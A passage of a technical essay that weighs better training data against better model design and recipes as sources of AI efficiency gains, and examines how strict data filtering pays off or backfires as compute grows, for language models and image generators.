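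Despite having bet on the data, Millidge (2026) also argues, in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop a model from getting bigger. One example is QK norm. In the attention mechanism, a network compares tokens by multiplying lists of numbers, then exponentiates the results to decide which tokens matter. In big networks, these products can grow so large that the exponentials overflow and training breaks down. QK norm prevents this by rescaling the lists before they are multiplied. It has little effect on the loss of a small model, so a small experiment would give it a multiplier of about 1, but Millidge considers it vital for training large models.

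Another example is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only a fraction of a network's parameters for each token. Millidge estimates that the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters without it and about 10 trillion with it. This kind of improvement is hard to express as a multiplier because the older design can't practically reach the same size.

The choice of test may also favour the data. OLMES consists largely of exam questions, and the makers of UltraFineWeb selected documents they expected to improve a model's performance. Some of the 12-fold gain could come from the exam preparation that Millidge describes, much as the MONET team's filter for attractive images helped their model get a better aesthetic score. Test scores are also noisier than loss. Patel and Han repeated some runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise, but the grid comparing all the combinations,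 at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, has only one seed per cell, so a small difference between two neighbouring cells means little.

### The improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied model design to explain a 2024 estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They found that a few changes accounted for most of the gain.

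They began by removing well-known innovations one at a time from a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Most gave less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements they tested gave a multiplier of 7.9 over an LSTM, an older kind of network. The product of the individual gains is 21.7, so design improvements overlap, just as Patel and Han's data and recipes seem to.

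A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. The team's explanation is that the size of some gains depends on the amount of compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to squeeze everything it remembers into a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly, which helps more as models and budgets grow. To see how this affects the multiplier, suppose that the loss *L* of each design falls toward the same floor *L₀* as compute *C* increases:

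old design: L − L₀ = A·C^(−a)

new design: L − L₀ = B·C^(−b)

If we ask how much less compute the new design needs to match the old design at budget *C*, the answer is

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

When *a* and *b* are equal, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every compute budget. When *b* is larger, the multiplier grows with compute, even if nobody invents anything new. With made-up values of *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.10, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, and about 16 for a million-fold increase.

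Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes to compare their compute efficiency. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical large training budget in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency from LSTMs to early Transformers.

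The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, a policy known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. The two policies give nearly the same results when compute is small, but differ more as it grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023, which matches Patel and Han's figure for recipes only by coincidence. The correction doesn't fit neatly under either better data or better model design, because it concerns the amount of data, not its quality, and leaves the network's design unchanged.

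The other innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose effect grows with compute account for 88 percent of that total.

The team extrapolated from models far smaller than any that developers used in 2023. Its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and its largest LSTM about 20 million, so a slight error in either exponent would change the total greatly. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The ranking is more secure than the size of the total, because the two main changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent.

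### How both studies can be right

Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to Transformers, the biggest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. It does cover the 2022 correction to model size, the other of the two changes they consider most important, but that correction would have made little difference at Patel and Han's budgets. Model design's lead over data is enormous when counted from 2012 but modest at best when counted from 2019.

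Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can greatly distort a measured rate of progress. In one example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers keeps the same design but is trained with more compute each year. Its efficiency seems to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them is a constant factor of 2.

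The studies also use different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss and ran no experiments on datasets. In the literature, they found gains from data of up to about 3-fold, but considered them too uncertain to include in their total. They note that Li and colleagues claimed a 10-fold gain for their best dataset, while most older web datasets in that work were within a factor of 3 of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. These compute budgets are 10 to 1,000 times larger than Patel and Han's biggest, so a large advantage for the best data is apparently not confined to tiny models.

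The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times the 3,360-fold gain that the team can explain, and better data might account for the difference. The person who shared Millidge's essay on a forum first cited the paper as support for it, then conceded having misread the results. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the earlier version, in which the gap was only about threefold, and suggested that on a naive reading data could have contributed at most that much. Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team does not claim that data fill the gap, which could also come from better ways of splitting text into tokens or from many small innovations. Fogelson added that the results don't explain broader improvements in what models can do, because the team measured loss and not performance on tasks.

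In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared language models' losses on one dataset with their losses on other datasets and tasks. They found that the training data determine how the two are related, while model size, training settings and the method of splitting text into tokens generally have little effect. Even replacing a Transformer like Llama with Mamba, which has a quite different architecture, changes the relation very little.

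So if a better architecture lowers the loss on one text, the data determine how much performance improves elsewhere, whereas better data can improve performance elsewhere even at the same loss. An experiment that measures loss on a single corpus misses this second gain, but Patel and Han's test scores include it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to curate data for performance and choose the architecture for training efficiency, which is close to Betker's view that everything except the data is a means of delivering compute. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding doesn't show how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, and Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers need less.

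### Adding up the whole improvement

Neither study accounts for all the progress that others have observed. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for the research group Epoch AI, lists estimates that pretraining improves several-fold a year, the lowest being about threefold. Even at that rate, the improvement over six years would be about 730-fold, compared with 15-fold in Patel and Han's experiment. Their experiment therefore divides the credit between data and model design for only a small part of the improvement. The rest might come from changes that work only at scale, from private data and recipes, or from errors in the estimates, which Ho considers very uncertain.

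Ho's own best guess, which also covers the training that follows pretraining, is about 10-fold a year. That would imply a million-fold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, but their designs don't look different enough to explain it. Ho therefore thinks that both better data and scale-dependent design matter, but has doubts about each. In favour of data, Ho points to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute, but this leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Some studies also tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

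Ho questions the explanation from scale, noting that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Models have also kept improving while training compute grew little, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to divide up a concrete saving. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy, matched its performance on tests taken from DataComp-LM for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following split:

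600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better-optimized code) × 8 (better data)

Only the total is measured, and Byrnes offers the factors as a plausible guess. Still, the guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are reasonably close to the 12.0 and 3.7 that Patel and Han published seven months later. The split also assumes that the improvements multiply, which Patel and Han's joint figure gives some reason to doubt.

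### What a comparison of released models adds

Experiments with small models can't show what has driven progress among the largest ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached this statistically, with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted the equation

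log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress shared by all developers. The developer term measures what the paper calls "secret sauce", which is whatever makes one company's models better than another's at the same compute. An effect of size *e* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/β). For example, *β* is 0.789 and the effect of the last period compared with the first is 0.692, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.877, or about 7.5.

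Differences between developers were much larger, up to a factor of 61. These differences reflect not only datasets but also fine-tuning methods, larger models used as teachers, and engineering skill, so we can't tell from the results how much of a company's advantage comes from data. Microsoft, which makes the Phi models that Millidge uses as an example of what better data can do at a fixed size, has one of the highest multipliers, about 60. Better data could explain this, but so could unusually good preparation for benchmarks like MMLU-Pro.

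At the frontier, computing power mattered more than either kind of efficiency. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier models' performance to compute. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 depends on an outside estimate of its size and training data, since OpenAI hasn't published them, but compute was still the largest factor when the team removed all models with estimates from that source.

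For smaller models, by contrast, the compute needed to score 15 percent, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among major developers. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to this drop. These gains may be a more useful precedent than GPT-4.5 for a developer of an image generator with a few billion parameters.

However, "compute" in this study depends on both model size and the amount of training data. Mertens and colleagues calculate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so training the same network on ten times as much text counts as ten times the compute. Some of what they attribute to scale is therefore more data, though not necessarily better data.

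The period they cover also ends before a sharp acceleration in progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyze figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They find that loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast. More compute, better recipes and better data could each produce such a drop. Patel and Han trained small models with old recipes on new data, and someone would have to do the same at OpenAI's scale to separate these causes.

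## Does filtering still help when computing power is plentiful?

In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data saved small models far more compute than newer recipes did. If Sutton's argument extends to curation, that advantage should shrink as computing power grows. Researchers have tested this mainly for filtering, and mainly on models that don't generate images.

A strict filter leaves fewer examples, so the model sees each one more often. This does no harm when computing power is limited, because training would end before the model could also use the discarded examples. But suppose a filter keeps the best 10 million of 100 million examples, and there is enough computing power to train on 400 million, counting repeats. The model then sees each good example 40 times. By then it has probably learned most of what they contain, and it may learn more from a mediocre example it has never seen than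 from seeing a good one for the fortieth time.

### What repeated text is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to measure how quickly data loses value when it is repeated. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on 178 billion tokens. One trained on text without repeats, and the other made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Repetition raised the loss by only 0.5 percent.

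More passes gave smaller and smaller gains. The team fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text, D′, that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant, which came out at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the same text | Worth in passes over fresh text |
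|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

In practice, results can be worse than the formula predicts. The loss of models trained for 44 passes started to rise partway through training.

The same formula shows how much value filtered text loses when it is repeated. If a filter keeps a tenth of a pool, the model makes ten passes over the filtered text to train on as many tokens as the whole pool contains. Those ten passes are worth as much as 7.8 passes' worth of fresh text, a loss of 22 percent, which a good filter can easily make up for. With four times as much training, the filtered text is worth about 1.5 pools of fresh text and the unfiltered text about 3.7, so the filtered tokens would have to be about 2.5 times as useful to break even.

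Muennighoff and colleagues also tested filters. Keeping only the quarter of the text that was most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia improved results on 19 tasks, even though the new model trained on most of that text twice. Removing duplicates did not help, and it left so little text that the model trained on it four times. The team recommends filtering only noisy datasets. Their main dataset, C4, was already a cleaned selection of web pages, so these results provide little evidence about filtering the raw web.

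### A filter that wins early and loses late

Goyal, Maini and colleagues accounted for differences in data quality in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024). They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. CLIP doesn't generate images, but it learns from the same kind of web data as image generators do.

The team started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter, which keeps a pair if an existing CLIP model judges that the caption fits the image. The filter kept about 10 percent of the pairs. When the models had trained on 128 million examples, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percent. Beyond about 450 million examples, however, the model trained on unfiltered data was more accurate. By that point, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

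The best threshold loosened gradually as the number of training examples grew. With another filter, which hides any writing in the image before scoring the match, keeping the top 10 percent of pairs was best for up to 100 million training examples, according to the team's fitted curves. The top 20 percent was best from 100 million to 350 million, and the top 30 percent after that.

To explain this, Goyal and colleagues give each group of examples a utility, *b*, which determines how fast the error falls as the model sees *n* examples:

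error = a·n^b + d

The constants *a* and *d* are the same for every group, and *b* is negative. The further it is below zero, the more the model learns. It was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. The team assumes that utility decays with repetition, so that after *k* repetitions it is

b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

where *τ* is the half-life. The best tenth therefore drops from −0.18 to −0.10 after 0.85 half-lives, and from then on the model learns more from a fresh example in the fourth-best tenth. In the experiments, the fourth repetition of the best tenth was already worth less than a first look at the third-best.

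The figure of 35 passes is not a general rule. CLIP learns by comparing each image with many captions, so a pool ten times as large allows a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues point out that filtering might therefore keep its advantage for much longer in a larger pool.

### Looser filters without any repetition

Besides repetition, another reason to loosen a filter is that strict filtering may select the wrong documents. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reported that aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that a filter's score only approximates quality, so filtering too aggressively selects for high scores rather than good documents.

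A team at Apple studied filtering without repetition in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Their filter ranks web documents by how closely they resemble practice questions from ten benchmarks. They trained more than 500 models with various filters and calculated the best retention rate at each compute budget. For one pool of lightly cleaned web text, called DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best percentage of tokens to keep was

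F = 0.006 × C^0.14

where *C* is training compute in FLOPs. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, C^0.14 is about 457, so the best choice is to keep 2.7 percent. At 10²³ FLOPs it is about 1,660, which gives 10 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best share by 1.38.

On another pool, Nemotron-CC, about 30 percent of which is text rewritten by a language model, the exponent was 0.25 and the best share to keep rose from about 2 percent to 22 percent over the same range. The team tested only four retention rates (3, 10, 30 and 100 percent), so both curves are approximate. They are also unsafe to extrapolate, since the formula for DCLM-RefinedWeb reaches 100 percent, meaning no further filtering, at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, while the one for Nemotron-CC reaches it at 4 × 10²⁵.

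Repetition can't explain these results, because no model saw the same text twice. The team thinks larger models can learn from noisy, varied text that only hinders small ones. In the main experiments, a larger compute budget meant both a larger model and more text. When the team fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best share of text to keep rose much more slowly, and keeping 30 percent was not the best choice at any budget below 10²⁴ FLOPs. Model size therefore seems to account for most of the shift.

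Filtering still helped at these budgets, with the top 10 percent giving a compute multiplier of 4.7 over no further filtering. But this filter selects text that resembles the tests. At about 6 × 10²² FLOPs on DCLM-RefinedWeb, the filtered model scored 66.5 on the ten target benchmarks and the unfiltered one scored 63.3. On 39 other benchmarks, both scored 44.2.

Strict filters would look worse in real training runs because developers would have to repeat the data. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens, and developers commonly train on more than 15 trillion, so they would have to go through it about 24 times.

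### Training on the raw web

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and asked which dataset gives the best model if compute is no obstacle. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Tokens kept | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 50.4% | Documents with fewer than two common English words, such as "the" |
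| Repetition | 45.3% | Documents that keep repeating lines, paragraphs or phrases |
| English | 28.2% | Documents that a classifier considers not to be English |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | All of the above, and more of the same kind |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | Also duplicates and text that a classifier rates as poor |

The team then trained models of different sizes on each version, going through the text many times. They measured loss on three cleaner collections, including educational web pages and synthetic articles. This made the test hard for models trained on the raw sample, because the test text was unlike much of what they had seen.

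At low compute, the raw sample gave the worst results. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on the raw sample than on data from the four looser filters. But models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw sample than on all five filtered versions after enough training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample had the lowest loss in the comparison.

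The raw sample's advantage over DCLM-Baseline is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter left only about 14 million tokens. But when these were replaced with 100 million tokens that had passed the same filter, the raw sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They then repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger samples. For each model size, they looked for the point at which training on raw text beats the best result RefinedWeb can give with any amount of training. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the raw text for the 670-million-token sample, three for 2 billion tokens, and ten for 10 billion, so a sample 15 times as large took roughly 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model reached that point on the smallest sample but never on the largest. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed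 fewer passes.

### Why junk does so little harm

If raw web text is good for large models, worse text might still hurt them. To test this, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample: random strings drawn from 10,000 made-up words, and additional web documents with their words in random order.

Random strings and scrambled documents both made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The random strings did little harm to the larger models, and a 20 percent dose improved results slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the ordinary text by eight to one. Its loss was still falling at that ratio.

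Scrambling destroys grammar but leaves some information behind, such as the fact that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear in the same document. By 11 billion tokens, a model trained without junk has gone through the same text 16 times, so the alternative to scrambled documents is more repetition rather than new text. However, the start of a document gives no clue that the rest is scrambled, and the model trained with scrambled documents lost its advantage on the first word.

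To explain why size matters, the team uses a very simple linear model. The data come from several tasks, some useful and some junk, and the inputs for one task never resemble those for another. The model has rank *r*, which means that it can learn only *r* independent patterns. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

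error = (sum of σⱼ² for all j > r) + noise

The best model of rank *r* learns the *r* strongest patterns and misses the rest. Suppose the junk has a strength of 3 and the useful task a strength of 2. A model of rank 1 learns only the junk, leaving an error of 4. A model of rank 2 learns both, so the junk does no harm. This result assumes unlimited data and perfectly distinguishable inputs. It illustrates how spare capacity could make junk harmless, but doesn't prove that a Transformer works this way.

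Capacity doesn't help against false statements. If enough documents say that the capital of France is Copenhagen, even a huge model will learn that. The paper includes a formula for how much a filter reduces the error on a question with one right answer:

gain = −log(p + (1 − p)·w/c)

Here *p* is the share of relevant training examples with the right answer, *c* is the share of right examples that the filter keeps, and *w* is the share of wrong ones it keeps. A filter that is twice as likely to keep right answers as wrong ones gains 0.29 if half the examples are right, but only 0.05 if 90 percent are. If a strict filter throws out nearly everything relevant, *c* can fall below *w*, and the gain becomes a loss.

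Common Crawl seems to be fairly accurate, at least on the kind of fact that appears in exams. The team searched it for documents relevant to questions in four subjects and asked a language model to judge them. On average, between 2 and 6 documents supported the correct answer, and at most 0.23 contradicted it. The check was very small, and false statements may be more common on other subjects.

### How much compute is enough

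Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on its RefinedWeb-filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They got similar answers whether they fixed the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 600 or the number of passes through the data at four. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the ratio of 600 implies a model of roughly 17 trillion parameters that goes through the whole pool about 40 times, while four passes imply a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

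The largest pretraining runs cited in the study used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 2,000 times less than the projected point at which raw text would beat RefinedWeb. The study also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030. The projection is a large extrapolation, because the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample tested. RefinedWeb is also not the strictest filter in the study, so the projection doesn't show when raw text would beat DCLM-Baseline or a filter loosened to suit the compute budget.

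The experiments cover only pretraining, and only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They leave out synthetic data, which could supply more good text and so delay the point at which raw text works better than filtered text. Duplicates are rarer in a small random sample than in the whole crawl. The pool also dates from before 2023, when the web contained little AI-generated text. The paper seems to have been discussed on social media, but no rebuttal or replication seems to have been published so far.

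In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that with low compute budgets, repeating well-filtered text can work better than using a larger, more loosely filtered set. For now, they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce.

These results support Sutton's position on filtering, since the advantage of a strict filter shrinks as compute grows and can eventually reverse. They are less of a problem for Betker, because the choice of dataset still matters. The raw pool does better at high compute because it contains more to learn from, even though it is less clean.

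### Keeping more without lowering the standard

Developers can adjust how often a model trains on a document instead of simply keeping or discarding it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin sorts its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, then uses about 1,000 small training runs to decide how often to sample from each group. The best documents can appear many times, but Marin also keeps poorer ones, partly because a model will have to handle messy text once people use it.

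A less wasteful filter also eases the trade-off. The usual tools extract text from web pages with simple rules and discard pages that score badly. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaced them with a language model that follows written instructions to either turn a page into clean text or reject it. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline from the same pages. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters also reached a lower loss on the new text than on DCLM's. So some of the shortage of good data comes from crude extraction methods.

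### From text to pictures

Image generators may suffer less from repetition than ordinary language models do. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for about 4 passes in an ordinary language model, but for up to 100 in one trained by diffusion. A likely reason is that diffusion training corrupts each example differently on every pass, so the model never gets quite the same task twice. Image generators train this way too, and researchers already repeat their data heavily. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) lists generators trained for 350 to 1,400 passes.

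If this carries over to image generation, a strict filter could keep its lead for longer there, but not forever, because diffusion language models also overfit eventually. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that they overfit sooner when the model is larger or the dataset smaller. An overfitted image generator can copy its training images, as Zhang and colleagues saw when they trained large networks on small sets.

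Poor examples may also do more lasting damage to an image generator than to a language model. The preceding text usually indicates what kind of document a language model is continuing, so the model can learn from bad writing without producing it. An image generator has only the prompt, so it can reproduce flaws that the captions don't mention, like the white wall behind the photographed paintings. A larger network won't change that, so the developer has to remove the flawed images or mention the flaws in their captions.

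No published experiment seems to vary both the strictness of the filter and the compute budget for an image generator. A filter can clearly be too strict, though. In *LACON* (2026), a study of training on uncurated images, the strictest filter tested kept about 5 percent of the data and gave the worst results.

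## What happens to an image generator when only the filtering of its training images changes?

*LACON* tested its strictest filter, looser filters and no filter at two model sizes, and the strictest filter gave the worst results. These comparisons make it unusually direct evidence of what filtering does to an image generator. MONET is the clearest example of what such filters discard, because its makers published a count for every stage.

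### From 2.9 billion images to 104 million

Aubin and colleagues took most of their images from LAION and COYO, two huge collections of captioned images from the web, and cut them down as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Size and looks | Drop LAION and COYO images smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or with an aesthetic score below 5.0 | about 91 million of 2.85 billion |
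| Merging | Add four smaller collections and the AI-generated pictures, and drop copies within each source | 121.1 million |
| Safety | Drop images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe | 118.6 million |
| Duplicates | Drop copies across sources, including cropped and flipped ones | 111.5 million |
| Source and watermarks | Drop the remaining small images, pictures from stock-photo sites and watermarked pictures | 103.8 million |

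When Aubin and colleagues launched the dataset in May 2026, they put the total at 104.9 million, but the revised paper gives 103.8 million.

The first stage does nearly all the filtering. Only about 3 percent of the LAION and COYO images were both large enough and attractive enough to pass, and the steps after the merge removed just 14 percent of what remained. Checking size and attractiveness first also saved money, because the team didn't have to pay to recaption discarded images.

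Some filtering stages have little to do with image quality. The safety stage drops an image if any one of three classifiers flags it, so it also removes some harmless pictures. The list of blocked websites includes Unsplash and Pexels, which Aubin and colleagues blocked because of where the pictures come from, even though most have no watermark.

Other developers keep a larger share of their images. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes filtering a pool of about 5 billion images down to 0.6 billion, or 12 percent, with checks for resolution, blur, duplicates and safety.

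Comparing MONET with a random sample of the raw pool tests all these stages together. To measure the effect of a filter alone, researchers have to keep the image pool and captions the same.

### One filter at six settings

The *LACON* team, from Microsoft Research and two universities, did this with 110 million images from public sources. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, captioned all of them. The team then measured five properties of each image:

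- An aesthetic score from 0 to 10.
- The probability, according to a classifier, that the image has a watermark.
- Clarity, which is high when brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels.
- Entropy, which measures how varied the shades of grey are. If a share *p* of the pixels has a given shade, the entropy is −Σ p·log₂ p. A blank image scores 0, and an image that uses all 256 shades equally scores 8.
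- Average brightness, from 0 to 1.

The strictest filter kept only images with an aesthetic score of at least 5.0 and a watermark probability of at most 0.3. The setting that kept 65 percent of the images relaxed these limits to 3.0 and 0.7. It also loosened the clarity and entropy thresholds but left the brightness limits unchanged.

The team trained a diffusion model called Sana, with 1.6 billion parameters, on each selection. Training always lasted 150,000 steps of 2,048 images, so the model saw the images in the smaller sets more often:

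| Share kept | Passes over the data | GenEval (out of 100) | DPG-Bench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 9 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 6 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 13.4 |
| 65% | 4 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |

Filtering too strictly was much worse than not filtering at all. Compared with the best setting, the strictest filter lowered the GenEval score by 9.7 points, while keeping every image lowered it by only 1.0. A developer who doesn't know where to set the thresholds should therefore choose looser ones.

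The last three rows are too close to rank with confidence. The team used 533 GenEval prompts, and with one picture per prompt, a score of 67 would have a standard error of about 2 points (less with several pictures). The score for counting objects goes from 50.3 to 44.1 to 48.1 to 53.4 as the share kept rises from 30 to 80 percent, which looks like noise. Still, all three measures are best at 65 percent, so the mild filter probably helped a little.

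### Filtering compared with a larger model

The team also trained a Sana model with 0.6 billion parameters at three of these settings:

| Share kept | GenEval, 0.6B | GenEval, 1.6B | FID, 0.6B | FID, 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.0 | 58.3 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| 65% | 62.8 | 68.0 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| 100% | 60.8 | 67.0 | 15.4 | 13.5 |

On unfiltered data, the larger model scores 6.2 GenEval points higher than the smaller one. The best filter adds only 2.0 points to the smaller model and 1.0 to the larger. However, filtering improves the smaller model's FID from 15.4 to 13.4, about as much as replacing it with the larger model does (to 13.5).

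Size gets too much credit in this comparison, because the smaller model trained for only 100,000 steps. With 2.7 times the parameters and 1.5 times the steps, the larger model used about 4 times as much training compute. This allows a rough estimate of the filter's compute multiplier for the smaller model. If scores rise by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, then

multiplier = 4^(gain from filtering / gain from the larger run)

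This is about 1.6 for GenEval (4^(2.0/6.2)), 1.2 for DPG-Bench and 4.3 for FID. Two model sizes are very few for this calculation, but the answer clearly depends on what the developer wants to improve.

The filter probably improves FID because the team measured it against MJHQ-30K, a collection of attractive images made by the commercial generator Midjourney. Removing ugly and watermarked images from the training set should bring a model's output closer to those pictures. It does much less to teach a model spatial relations, such as how to put a dog to the left of a chair.

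A badly chosen filter can more than cancel the benefit of a larger model. The 1.6-billion-parameter Sana model scored 58.3 on GenEval when trained on the most strictly filtered data, while the smaller model scored 60.8 when trained on all the data. Compared with no filtering, the strictest filter lowered the larger model's score by 8.7 points and the smaller model's by 5.8. This agrees with the finding for language models that the best filter is less strict when more compute is available, although the larger Sana model also made more passes over the small filtered dataset (56 against 37).

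### Too few images, or the wrong ones?

The strictest filter in the *LACON* experiment kept only about 5.5 million images. The experiment can't show whether the resulting model did badly because it was trained on each image 56 times or because the filter selected a poor set. Separating the two explanations would have required training another model on a random 5 percent of the pool.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test on other data in *i1*, a Princeton study of more than 300 controlled experiments. They mixed 11 public image collections in equal proportions, then cut each one to a random subset without shortening the training. With 4.4 million images in total, which works out to about 58 passes through the data, the DPG-Bench score fell from 85.56 to 84.67. With 1.1 million images and about 230 passes, it was 84.71. The score on a test of writing long texts inside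 images fell more clearly with 1.1 million images, from 0.384 to 0.349.

Repetition therefore lowered the DPG-Bench score by about 0.9 points, while LACON's strictest filter lowered it by 2.0 relative to no filtering. Zeng and colleagues don't give GenEval scores for these runs, and GenEval is the benchmark where LACON's score fell most. Repetition may explain some of the damage, but the filter's choice of images was probably the bigger problem.

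These results also support the idea that image generators tolerate repetition better than ordinary language models. In another test, Zeng and colleagues cut ImageNet-22K, a collection of labelled photographs, from 13.7 million images to 0.4 million. They trained the model on each remaining image about 640 times, and quality fell only slightly. The loss became substantial at 0.1 million images. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model copies its training images, so they could miss one of the main risks of repetition.

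If a random twentieth of the images is nearly enough, a carefully chosen fraction might be better still. Researchers call this data pruning, and *Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) defines the goal as finding a subset that preserves or even improves a model's performance. In *Pruning then Reweighting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used another model's features to choose a subset of CIFAR-10, then weighted those images differently in training. The resulting generator was comparable to one trained on all the images and trained 2.34 to 8.32 times faster. This suggests that many of the images were redundant, though CIFAR-10 is a very small dataset.

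### The best-scoring images are not the most useful

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, compared several ways of choosing half of 30 million LAION images. They trained a small autoregressive generator for three passes over each selection, and for three passes over the full set:

| Training images | FID | GenEval (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 19.70 | 0.263 |
| Half chosen by aesthetic score | 17.36 | 0.260 |
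| Half chosen by clarity | 17.85 | 0.225 |
| Half chosen by Alchemist | 16.20 | 0.265 |
| All images, with twice as much training | 17.48 | 0.275 |

The aesthetic filter improved FID a lot, again measured against MJHQ-30K, but did not improve GenEval. The clarity filter led to a clearly lower GenEval score than random selection. The half of the data that Alchemist selected also beat the full dataset on FID but not on GenEval, so the paper's claim that half the data can outperform all of it depends on the measure.

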